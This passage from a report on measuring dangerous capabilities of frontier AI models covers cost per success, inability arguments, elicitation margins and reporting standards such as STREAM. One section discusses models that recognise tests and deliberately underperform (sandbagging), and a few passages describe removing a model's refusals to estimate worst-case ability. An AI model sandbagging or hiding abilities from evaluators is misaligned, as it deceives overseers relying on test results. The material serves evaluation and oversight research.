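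The experiment also shows how a rising curve can mislead. The apparent improvement from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR timed their final versions again. Their curves had risen steadily because they showed the best result so far, and training times vary by chance. Anyone who plots a capability curve this way from a noisy measure needs to repeat the final measurement.

### Cost per success

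A larger compute budget can lower the cost per success. AISI and Irregular recommend reporting this figure, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If attempts are independent, and each costs c and succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so its expected cost is c/p.

Suppose a short attempt costs $2 and succeeds 5% of the time, while a long one costs $10 and succeeds 40% of the time. The short attempts cost $2/0.05 = $40 per success and the long ones $10/0.40 = $25. Five short attempts would cost the same as one long one, but the chance that at least one succeeds would be only 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

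Past some point, extra spending mostly prolongs runs that would fail anyway. If a $40 attempt succeeded 60% of the time, each success would cost $67 on average. AISI and Irregular found that cost per success first fell and then rose as they increased the budget, and they suggest using the lowest point to choose a budget. That choice suits a buyer who wants many solutions cheaply. A tester looking for dangerous abilities should spend more per attempt, because a $40 attempt might solve tasks that the model never solves for $10.

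An average over many tasks can also mislead. Suppose each attempt costs $2, and a model solves one task 80% of the time and never solves another. If it attempts both equally often, its overall cost per success is $5, even though a success on the first task costs $2.50 and the model can't solve the second at any budget.

### Paying for long runs

An obvious objection is the expense. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Jorgensen and colleagues describe a full evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks, which at $10 a run would cost about $5,400 per model. A large developer or a government institute can easily afford that, but a small academic group may not be able to afford it for twenty models. Costs are also growing, since some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens.

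Testers can save money by running fewer repeats. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise or has stopped changing. The tool cut between 57% and 97% of planned runs with little effect on the scores, though it requires extra data when the success rate is below 1%. AISI tried it on public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, where runs are short, so the savings on long agent tasks may differ.

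A buyer choosing between agents can save even more by testing all of them briefly, then spending the rest of the money on the promising ones. On SWE-bench, this cost 6.6% as much as testing every agent in full, according to *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026). The same study compared the agents with the best accuracy for their price on seven benchmarks. In 27 of 35 comparisons between one of these agents and the next most expensive, it was unclear from the data whether the more expensive one was better.

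*EarlyEval* (2026) uses a riskier method, predicting from the early part of a run whether it will succeed. On three benchmarks, its predictions roughly preserved the scores of agents left out of the training data. A much stronger new model would be a harder test because it may recover late in runs that earlier agents would have failed.

### Budgets that no customer would pay

Some of these budgets look far too large for ordinary use. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, separates two reasons for rising costs. Models may be doing larger tasks, or they may cost more relative to what a human would charge for the same task. Only the second kind of increase could make them too expensive to use.

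The Last Ones needs tens of millions of tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of only about $80 for budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Twenty hours of an expert's time would cost $3,000 at $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for NanoGPT contributors. The objection is much stronger for NanoGPT, where human labour was better value for any budget above about $3,000.

Prices per token are also falling, so an attack that costs too much today may be cheap in a year. Readers can use a capability curve to find the score at whatever budget they consider realistic, which they can't do with a single score.

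### Predicting long runs from short ones

The number of tokens that long runs use would matter less if short runs could predict their results. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens each were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. Together, those runs use at most 20 million tokens, compared with up to 27 billion for the full evaluation.

Telling two generations of models apart is easier than predicting what the newer one can do, though. Jorgensen and colleagues also found that new models can do tasks that older models could not, and that these tasks are hard to predict from the older models. Token use is also erratic. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites earlier work in which one of two identical runs used 30 times as many tokens as the other. Testers could still use short runs to check whether a new model is stronger, then save the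 long runs for hard tasks that no earlier model has solved.

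## Whether testing can show that a model lacks an ability

A developer who wants to release a model without extra safeguards has to argue that the model can't do some dangerous thing. That argument requires an upper bound on the model's ability. A low score doesn't provide one, because better elicitation might raise the score.

Developers often make the argument anyway. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls it an "inability argument": the system poses no unacceptable risk because it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, even if it tries. The paper sketches such an argument but doesn't claim the sketch would be sufficient. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues work out a version for cyberattacks, as a template for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable.

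### Three claims and the evidence each needs

"The model can't do it" can mean three quite different things.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model failed this test | Complete run records, a grader that accepts right answers, and enough attempts to state a confidence limit |
| No method the evaluator could try makes the model succeed | A record of everything the testers tried, signs that further work had stopped helping, results after fine-tuning, and checks for sandbagging |
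| Nobody will make the model succeed before the next test | All of the above, plus a forecast of later gains, a margin to cover them, a date for the next test and control over who has the model |

Even a plain report of failure has a statistical limit. If a model fails all of n independent attempts at a task, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its success rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is about 3% for 100 attempts. At 3% per attempt, an attacker who can try 100 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. A hundred failures therefore rule out a reliable ability, but not one that would satisfy an attacker who can retry cheaply.

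It is even harder to show that a model will still lack an ability in the future. In the lower-bound argument, a model's ability, C(m), is its best expected score over a permitted set of elicitation methods, E. An evaluator can try only a sample of the methods in E. E also grows as people invent new scaffolds and training methods, so C(m) can rise even if the model itself stays the same.

### Searching until the gains stop

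Goemans and colleagues, like METR, want testers to keep improving the elicitation until further rounds yield little improvement. Testers should also watch public leaderboards for techniques that work on similar models, and give their transcripts to an independent reviewer. A threat from amateurs requires less of this work than a threat from experts.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that there will always be some way to improve a model's score, so there is "no clear boundary" on how much elicitation is enough.

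A plateau in scores is also evidence only about the kinds of methods the testers tried. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had stronger models write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The questions came from four benchmarks about what people believe and want, and the stronger models saw only 5% of them while writing the scaffolds. On the hidden test questions, the best scaffold raised average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91. Most of the gain came from moving unreliable reasoning into ordinary code, giving each type of question its own procedure, and enforcing the answer format. Longer reasoning and extra samples mattered much less. A tester who had tried only those two methods could have mistaken a plateau for the model's limit.

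Some of this gain reflects the tests more than the model. On one benchmark, the best scaffolds found rules that produce the answers, so code could do most of what the test required.

### Fine-tuning on the task

Training a model on tasks like those in the test is a stronger way to reveal its abilities than prompting. It may also teach the model new abilities, but this is acceptable when estimating an upper bound, because an attacker could do the same training and an overestimate is safer than an underestimate.

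Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, used this method on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss before its release. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They removed the model's refusals and trained it further on biology and on hacking exercises. Its biology scores rose clearly, partly because it no longer refused to answer. Its hacking scores barely changed, and in simulated networks every model they tried scored 0% without hints. The trained model beat OpenAI's o3 on only one in-house test, by one point, and OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" capability threshold.

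This is good evidence about what a capable team could have achieved in 2025. Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why the true ceiling may be higher, including their small training sets, their simple scaffolds and the extra pre-training they didn't attempt. They also estimated, by extending a fitted curve, that the model would reach 75% on professional-level hacking exercises with 367 tries per challenge.

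Fine-tuning can fail to reveal an ability if the training examples are worse than what the model could already do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives an example from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. AI agents check their score on these tasks about eight times as often as human experts, so training them to imitate people might make them worse. Barnett and Thiergart add that testers can't write training examples for a type of attack that no human has discovered.

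### Tests easier than the real harm

A model can't cause a harm if it lacks a simpler skill that the harm requires. Goemans and colleagues base their safety case on this reasoning. The developer picks the easiest harmful scenarios, such as a non-expert using the model to find and exploit software flaws, and tests the model on standard hacking exercises that represent them. If the model can't help a non-expert perform at the level of a beginner in security, it probably can't help with anything harder.

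Easier tests also give earlier warning. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a model completes each with probability 50%, independently of the others. It finishes the whole attack about once in 1,000 runs, so 100 full runs would most likely all fail. In tests of the separate steps, the model would succeed about half the time on each. If a better scaffold then raised its success rate on each step to 90%, it would finish the whole attack about 35% of the time.

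The reasoning fails if the simpler skill isn't necessary. A model's strengths differ from a person's, and it may reach the same result without the step it fails. Barnett and Thiergart also warn that a model that narrowly fails every component task might pick up the missing skills during use, from material in its context. Testers under commercial pressure have a reason to choose tasks that the model does badly on, so Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders validate the choice.

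Easier tests can no longer show that a model lacks an ability once models pass them, as leading models now do on AISI's simulated networks. A developer then needs a different argument, for example that safeguards prevent the model from using the ability.

### A tester at least as able as the feared user

Redwood Research proposes testing a model with a team that is at least as capable of misusing it as the people who pose the threat. For example, 100 full-time contractors probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might use a model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. If the team can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably can't either. This is easier to check than a claim about every possible method, because it only requires comparing the two groups' labour, skill and access.

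Barnett and Thiergart accept the principle for misuse but doubt that current testers meet the standard. Matching a state's experts is especially hard, partly because the best evidence of what they can do is secret.

The comparison also goes out of date. Redwood Research concedes that no team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, which may later publish much better scaffolds or training methods. Developers therefore have to forecast improvements and repeat the tests as methods change. In each new round of tests, the test team can use the same published methods as the attackers, so it keeps its advantage.

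Repeating the tests helps only while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can respond to a bad result. Once a model is stolen or openly released, nobody can recall the copies. A claim that nobody will make the model succeed then has to hold indefinitely, rather than only until the next test.

Users also send far more requests than testers do. If one request in 100,000 draws out a dangerous answer, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of finding one, but 10 million requests would produce about 100. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from test queries to estimate how this risk grows with use. The forecast assumes that test queries resemble those users will send, which is reasonable for ordinary customers but not for attackers.

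### A margin for later scaffolds

A developer can allow for future improvements by acting before the measured score reaches the dangerous level. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) recommended such a "safety buffer" in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. One of their examples was Anthropic's rule at the time, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts.

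To estimate how large the buffer should be, they reviewed published techniques for improving a finished model and expressed each technique's benefit as a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with the technique as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the gain is C′/C. Most techniques had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Any fine-tuning they needed typically took less than 1% of the original training compute.

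The gain in points depends on the benchmark. On one mathematics test in the review, 200 times as much compute raised the score from 52% to 72%. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, a fivefold gain in compute adds 20 × log 5 / log 200, or about 6 points, and a twentyfold gain adds about 11.

These estimates are old and rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the papers they used may have used benchmarks that favored their techniques. The team also had too little data to estimate the combined gain from several techniques, though they suspected diminishing returns.

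In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made forecasts for January 2026 with both light and strong elicitation. They ran 17 models in one simple scaffold for the light forecasts and added the best public results for the strong ones.

| Source | Comparison | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, measured | Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, simple scaffold and best public one | 33% | 62% |
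| Pimpale and colleagues, forecast | Best models on SWE-bench Verified, light and strong elicitation | 54% | 87% |
| Pimpale and colleagues, forecast | Best models on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, light and strong elicitation | 55% | 66% |
| Qian and colleagues, measured | GPT-5.4-mini on four benchmarks, before and after the best scaffold | 49% | 91% |

Pimpale and colleagues expected models with strong elicitation to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, and models with light elicitation to reach it about two years later. On Cybench, the gap was only six months. They think it was smaller because people had put far less effort into Cybench. A small gap in past results may therefore reflect a lack of effort, so using it to justify a small margin is risky.

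The outcome can depend on which past gain the developer uses. Suppose a developer wants extra safeguards for any model that could reach 60% on some set of hacking tasks, and its model scores 30% on a sample of 100. The one-sided 95% upper limit for that set-up is about 38%. Adding the 11 points from the Cybench forecast gives 49%, which is below the threshold, but adding the 29 points that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained on SWE-bench gives 67%, so the model would need the extra safeguards.

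All of these forecasts could also be too low. Pimpale and colleagues left out gains from letting models use more compute during a test. Their interval for the March 2026 date ran from October 2025 to September 2027. But further training may add less to a model that its developer has already trained heavily as an agent. Wallace and colleagues give this as one reason training gpt-oss on hacking exercises helped so little.

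Qian and colleagues' results raise a newer concern that if strong models can write scaffolds for weaker ones, each new release may also increase what older models can do. The margin for a model released today would then have to allow for scaffolds written by next year's models.

Developers can use a smaller margin if they test often and at the right moments. According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), company safety frameworks mostly call for a new assessment after training events, such as a finished training run, and treat gains from scaffolds as an open problem. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and commits the company to watch for new techniques and reassess as needed.

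Models can also change between releases. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before. A margin for scaffolds would not be designed to cover a change in the model itself, so a developer has to retest each new version.

Barnett and Thiergart object to relying on buffers at all. A buffer works only if warning signs appear well before the danger, but the gap may be smaller than expected, or one improvement may produce both at once.

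### Models that recognise tests or underperform

Some models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently. If a model deliberately underperforms, which is called sandbagging, its results still give a valid but looser lower bound on its ability, while an upper bound based on them can be false. For example, the 3% upper limit on a model's success rate after 100 straight failures assumes that the model would fail at the same rate in real use. If the model is sandbagging, another 1,000 failures add almost no evidence that it lacks the ability.

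Detecting deliberate underperformance is difficult. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and another team had to identify which ones. The second team classified one of the five correctly without training the models and two when it could train them, both worse results than guessing would give.

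Training on a single correct example from the test was enough to restore the full performance of every sandbagging model, but training on other tasks was not. Training also raised the scores of some honest models, so a higher score afterward doesn't prove that a model was holding back. This ambiguity matters little for estimating an upper bound on ability, because the tester should use the higher score either way.

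The study covered only five models, and the team had built the underperformance into them. Taylor and colleagues caution that full performance may be easier to restore in such models than in one that deliberately underperforms without being made to. They still recommend training on the task as the best short-term precaution.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that a statistical model of question difficulty, fitted to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, could detect "naive" sandbagging, meaning crude forms of deliberate underperformance. Those benchmarks measure how safely models behave, so the method still needs testing on dangerous abilities.

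A report that claims a model lacks an ability should state how the testers looked for these problems and what they found. It should give the share of runs in which the model mentioned being tested, any results that fell well below those of similar models, and the scores before and after fine-tuning. It should also give the number of suspicious runs the testers could not explain. If any of those runs were on the tasks that matter, the developer can report that the model failed but shouldn't claim that it lacks the ability. Finding no signs of these problems is only weak reassurance, given how the detection team did in the contest.

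### Whether bounded evidence is enough

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests with current methods can't establish an upper bound on a model's abilities, however thorough the testers are. Testers check only the threats they have thought of and the methods they know. The problem is worst for a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, because it might use abilities that no human has managed to bring out.

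Defenders of inability arguments can reply that other industries don't wait for proof either. Goemans and colleagues note that nuclear power, aviation and railways all use safety cases. A safety case is an argument that a risk is acceptable, which is a lower standard than proof that an accident can't happen. Goemans and colleagues' template lists "defeaters", or ways the argument could fail, so that the developer can address each one and reviewers can see what remains.

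A failed test is also real evidence, and its strength depends on the elicitation. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If their methods would reveal it nine times in ten, a failure lowers that chance to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8),

or about 2%. If their methods would reveal it only three times in ten, the chance falls only to 15%.

The dispute is largely about whether anyone can know that detection rate. Testers can estimate it by hiding a known ability in a model and checking whether their methods recover it, as the sandbagging contest did. Redwood Research points out that the models in such trials underperform by design, which may differ from how underperformance would arise naturally, and that the trials can only cover abilities testers already know how to observe. Nuclear engineers can base their estimates on decades of operating records,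 and Goemans and colleagues accept that methods from other industries don't necessarily transfer well to AI.

The case that testing can show a model lacks an ability is strongest when the model stays on secure servers, the threat is a particular kind of user, and the developer retests whenever the model or the available scaffolds improve. A test team can then show that it is more capable than the users it represents, and the claim only has to hold until the next test. The sceptics have the better argument when anyone can download the model or when it might act on its own.

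## What reporting standards require and how far they are followed

A claim that a model lacks an ability depends on how hard the testers tried to bring the ability out, so readers need a record of that effort, which they often don't get. Leaderboards, model reports, research papers and company blogs use different formats, and many leave out settings that readers need to compare results.

Since 2025, researchers and government bodies have proposed standards for what a report should contain. The standards described below are all voluntary and separate from legal duties to report.

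### STREAM's minimum and full-credit levels

STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports") is the most detailed standard. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, though much of it would also suit tests of hacking.

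The standard has 28 criteria, which cover the threat, the test and its grading, elicitation, the model's performance, the scores it is compared with, and the interpretation. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum level and a full point for meeting its "full credit" level. Only information in the model report itself counts, so a report gets no credit for human experts' scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

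Three criteria concern elicitation.

| Subject | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the testers used, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether it had its full safeguards | If none was the released version, an estimate of the difference in ability |
| Safeguards | Which were active in each test, and whether the testers tried to get around them | How hard they tried, for example in hours, or why they didn't try |
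| Methods | Prompting, sampling of answers, tools, any fine-tuning and whether there was a scaffold; for agents, the scaffold or how the testers developed it | Much more detail, including the fine-tuning data, how the testers designed the prompts, the limit on time or tokens, and settings such as temperature |

The token limit appears only in the last column, so a report can meet the minimum without stating it. This is a serious gap for agent tests, whose results can depend heavily on that limit.

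STREAM recommends testing models both with and without safeguards. The version without safeguards shows what an attacker might get after defeating them, but it isn't always more capable. In two tests of OpenAI's o1, the version with safeguards scored higher. STREAM suggests that fine-tuning a model to stop refusing may also make it less capable.

### What STREAM's own examples reveal

Each criterion comes with an invented example of good reporting. In the elicitation example, the testers generate five answers to each question and keep the highest-scoring one. If a question still scores low, they try up to three more times with different wording. An ordinary user has no answer key and couldn't pick out the best answer this way, so the score overstates what they would get.

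This still counts as good reporting under STREAM because the standard covers the quality of the report, not of the test. A reader who knows about the eight tries can discount the score, but could not do so if the report gave only the final percentage.

To meet the minimum standard for results, a report must give a suitable summary figure with a confidence interval or similar measure. For full credit, it must also state the number of runs. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to usually be the most useful figures, because a single dangerous answer could matter even if the average answer is harmless.

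The standards leave the choice of interval to the tester, which can mislead readers. In their example, an invented model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. Its scores have a standard deviation of 8.2 points between runs, which alone would give an interval of about 1.96 × 8.2/√10, or 5.1 points, on either side. The reported interval extends 5.2 points on either side, so it seems to leave out the uncertainty from testing on one particular set of questions. A report should state which kind of uncertainty its interval covers.

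STREAM also asks what scores would count as strong evidence that a model has or lacks the ability, and whether the testers chose those scores in advance. In its example, a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test would be strong evidence against expert-level ability, and a higher score would call for more testing. Another example gives one model's results under several conditions:

| Conditions | Mean score | 95% interval |
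|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.3% | 42.1–52.5% |
| Extra scaffolding | 52.6% | 47.9–57.3% |
| Extra scaffolding, a larger budget and the best of five answers | 63.7% | 58.9–68.5% |

If the 60% threshold applied to this test, the developer could rule out the ability under standard conditions but not under the strongest ones. A threshold therefore has to come with the conditions under which it applies. The table also can't show how much the larger budget alone helped, because the last row also changes the number of answers, and the 11-point gain reflects both changes.

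The criteria on interpretation are unusual for a technical standard. They call for the developer to report what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong, what performance it expects in the near future, how much time staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed. A rushed schedule, which benchmark scores would not reveal, could affect how far readers trust a conclusion.

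### Guidance from governments

The US draft on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, is broader and less specific. NIST released it on 30 January 2026, and the International Network's July guide still cited the initial public draft. The draft's nine practices run from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results. The Box Commons, a group that promotes independent checks on AI behaviour, writes in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that the draft treats the scaffold as one of the test settings and also covers limits on tokens, time and cost, and when an agent should stop.

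According to the comment from Princeton University, NIST's draft distinguishes variation in a model's answers from variation due to the choice of tasks, and warns that a statistical analysis may not account for differences in prompts or in the test environment. The draft suggests that testers consider publishing results for each task as well as the average, and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want NIST to also ask testers to report the variation between runs on each task.

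The case for transcripts is persuasive because a final accuracy score treats a wrong charge or refund the same as a harmless formatting mistake. In a review of full transcripts from tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, wrong charges or refunds were the most common rule violation for every model.

NIST is also working on templates for public documents about models and datasets. Its July 2026 draft, which was open for comment until 16 September, lists fields that a document should or could include. NIST plans to submit the finished draft to a standards organisation as a proposed voluntary standard. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) notes that templates could help organisations that can't afford to develop their own. Optional fields would make the templates easier for these organisations to use, but if each developer fills in different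 ones, readers still won't be able to compare reports.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science concentrates on records. In its guide, the network asks testers to keep full logs of the model's work and of any AI judge's marking, and to record the model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings. Testers should report the reasoning effort, meaning how much a model reasons before answering, beside the score. They should also report if a model mentions that it is being tested.

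*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a shorter guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), asks evaluators of all kinds to explain the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. Readers need to know if the developer paid the evaluator, even though a paid evaluator may do honest work.

ISED wants confidence intervals in almost every report. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has an interval from 74% to 89%, so a rival's score of 87% may not show that the rival is better. That is right for 100 questions, but checking whether intervals overlap is a crude way to compare models. With 1,000 questions each, scores of 83% and 87% have intervals of about 80.7–85.3% and 84.9–89.1%, which overlap slightly even though the difference is 2.5 standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance.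 Reports that compare models should therefore give an interval for the difference.

The table compares what the standards ask testers to disclose or document.

| Standard | Scaffold | Budget | Attempts | Uncertainty | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, minimum | Whether there was one; for agents, which one or how the testers developed it | No requirement | How the testers sampled answers | Interval or standard error | Whether the score is strong evidence for or against the ability |
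| STREAM, full credit | Detailed description | Limit on time or tokens | Number of runs | The same, given in text, a table or a labelled graph | Which scores would show that the ability is present or absent, and when the testers chose them |
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | One of the test settings | Tokens, time, cost and stopping conditions | Trials per task | Variation from answers and from the choice of tasks | Claims with suitable qualifications |
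| International Network | Mostly left to guides on agents | Reasoning effort | Number of trials and how the testers combined them | Standard error or interval | Outside its scope, apart from the purpose of the test |
| ISED | Any setting that could affect the result | No separate item | Whether the test represents one try or many | Interval in almost every report | Purpose, limits and conflicts of interest |

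Uplift studies, which test how much a model helps people, need different guidance, and STREAM v1 doesn't claim to be sufficient for them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a first draft on that subject, open for comment until February 2027.

### Whether a report must say "lower bound"

None of the 28 questions on STREAM's checklist covers whether a score is a lower bound, and neither ISED nor the International Network requires scores to be labelled that way. Princeton University's practice-by-practice comment on the NIST draft mentions no such rule. STREAM comes closest, with a question about which scores would rule an ability in or out. McCaslin and colleagues also note that results under varied conditions give clues to the upper and lower bounds of performance.

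A compulsory "lower bound" label would often be wrong, because leaked answers or a faulty grader can push a score above the model's real ability. A better rule would require developers to state what they claim the score shows, and to justify calling it a lower bound if they do so. They should also have to report whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out, which none of STREAM's 28 questions covers.

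### One result, reported badly and fully

Suppose a developer tests a model called Q-2 on NetBreach, a set of hacking tasks. Both are invented. Its model report contains one line:

"Q-2 scored 9% on NetBreach, far below the 71% achieved by human professionals."

The sentence is true, but it leaves out nearly everything that matters. A full entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out whether Q-2 can break into small company networks; one of three tests behind the decision on cyber safeguards |
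| Model | The released version, and an otherwise identical version trained not to refuse |
| Tasks | 150, of which 50 were for tuning and 100 for the final score; one sample task in an appendix |
| Scaffold | A public ReAct agent with a command line and Python; no internet access; summaries replace old context after 150,000 tokens |
| Elicitation | Three staff tried six set-ups on the tuning tasks over two weeks and kept the best |
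| Budget | 10 million tokens per attempt; 12% of attempts reached the limit |
| Attempts | Five per task, each from a fresh start; no reruns |
| Grading | A program checks for a hidden code; staff read all 320 passing runs and found no cheating |
| Result without refusals | 64% on average (95% interval for tasks of this kind: 56–72%); 78% of tasks solved at least once in five attempts |
| Result as released | 9% on average; most failures were refusals, and staff made no attempt to get around the safeguards |
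| Other conditions | Without refusals: 60% with 5 million tokens per attempt, and 61% in a second scaffold with 10 million |
| Human comparison | Eight professionals averaged 71%, with four hours per task |

The interpretation could then read: "Without refusals, Q-2 solves at least 57% of tasks like these in this set-up, with 95% confidence, and more compute would probably raise the figure. The 9% result shows how the safeguards respond to direct requests and does not show that Q-2 lacks the skill."

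The 57% is the one-sided limit for the 64% average, based on how much results varied between tasks. The final clause matters most to readers worried about misuse, because someone who bypasses the safeguards would have a model that does almost as well as the professionals.

A developer could use 9%, 64% or 78% as the headline figure for the same experiment. It would prefer the lowest if it wanted to look safe and the highest if it had a product to sell. Requiring developers to report the whole entry makes either choice easy to spot.

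A plain sentence explaining what a result means also helps readers who aren't engineers. The Box Commons names two insurers, Armilla AI and Relm Insurance, that already use evaluation data to price liability cover for companies that operate AI. An insurer that saw only the 9% figure could badly misjudge the risk.

### What three model reports left out

The best audit of model reports is small and fairly old. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. For most tests, two people graded the report separately, and all three authors then settled disagreements. They sent their grades to the companies for comment.

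Reed and colleagues count 23 criteria, or 28 if alternatives, such as the rules for human and automatic graders, are counted separately. For 16 of the 23, at least one report met the minimum on at least one test, and for eight of those 16, a report earned full credit. No report met the minimum for the remaining seven criteria.

Elicitation methods were among those seven. The reports may have mentioned a prompt or a tool, but none gave everything on STREAM's minimum list for any test. None included a sample question or a concrete description of what would prove its conclusions wrong. Readers therefore couldn't judge how hard the testers had tried.

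Single tests did worse than the combined figures suggest, because each report omitted different things.

| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory methods | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

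All three reports used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models find problems in laboratory work. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. Each report would have been better if it had included both.

The o3 report also shows how the form of a question can hide progress. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct option, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. OpenAI said which version it used and clearly explained a similar change to ProtocolQA, but readers couldn't tell how much the choice of virology test version affected the results.

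Leaving out human scores can make a result look less important. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took the harder version of the virology test and Gemini took the easier one, but it is still far more informative than knowing only that Gemini had improved on its predecessor.

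Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. With so few questions, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

All three auditors also helped write STREAM, and they accept that the grading required some judgement. The companies published their reports before STREAM existed, so the audit is a baseline for later comparisons, not a test of compliance. It probably overstates how well the industry as a whole reports, because the auditors chose reports that were among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies had published no report for their flagship models, or had said too little about these tests for a useful comparison.

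A simple total would obscure the most serious omission, which is missing information about elicitation. If each of STREAM's 23 criteria is worth one point, a report that lacks this information but fully meets every other criterion would score 20, or 87%. Anyone using STREAM to compare developers should therefore look at the three elicitation grades separately.

### Reasons for keeping details private

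Publishing some details could help an attacker. A test of weapons knowledge may contain dangerous answers, and a description of how testers defeated a model's safeguards shows others how to do it. ISED advises evaluators to withhold such material and to explain how they made and checked the dataset, perhaps with harmless invented examples. STREAM allows heavy redaction. In its sample question about modifying a pathogen, it redacts the pathogen, the method and most of the answer, but still shows the kind of task and states that the question is about average in difficulty.

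The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold some facts, but it doesn't cover most of what the 2025 reports left out. The number of runs, the token limit and the confidence interval would help an attacker very little. A developer can also report, without revealing what worked, that staff spent 200 hours trying to defeat the safeguards.

Trade secrets raise a similar problem, since a scaffold may be a valuable product with prompts that took months to engineer. STREAM doesn't require companies to publish proprietary methods, and testers who use a public agent, such as the ReAct agent in AISI's Inspect toolkit, can just name it. A company could report two scores, one from its private scaffold and one from a public scaffold. Outsiders with access to the model could then check the public score, and the gap between the two would show roughly how much the private scaffold adds.

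Companies may also object to the work involved. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that developers write model reports under commercial deadlines, with several teams working at once. They kept the extra work small by asking mainly for facts that a careful tester already has, and they provide a three-page template. Many of their sample answers took only a few sentences. Some items missing from the 2025 reports, such as the number of questions in a published benchmark, would have been just as easy to provide.

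Additional experiments, such as running a test in a second scaffold or recruiting human experts, may take weeks and more money than a small evaluator has. STREAM allows for this by giving full credit to a report that explains why the testers didn't vary the conditions. The International Network leaves open which practices evaluators with little money should put first. They could sensibly start by reporting the scaffold, the token limit and the number of attempts, because these details cost almost nothing to report and can change what a score means.

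The objection about gaming is stronger. ISED warns that a developer can train on published questions directly or use them to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators have to withhold a large part of the test to reduce the risk substantially. Reed and colleagues reply that publishing a single sample question preserves many of the benefits of secrecy. For the 33-question weapons test, that would have meant revealing 3% of the questions.

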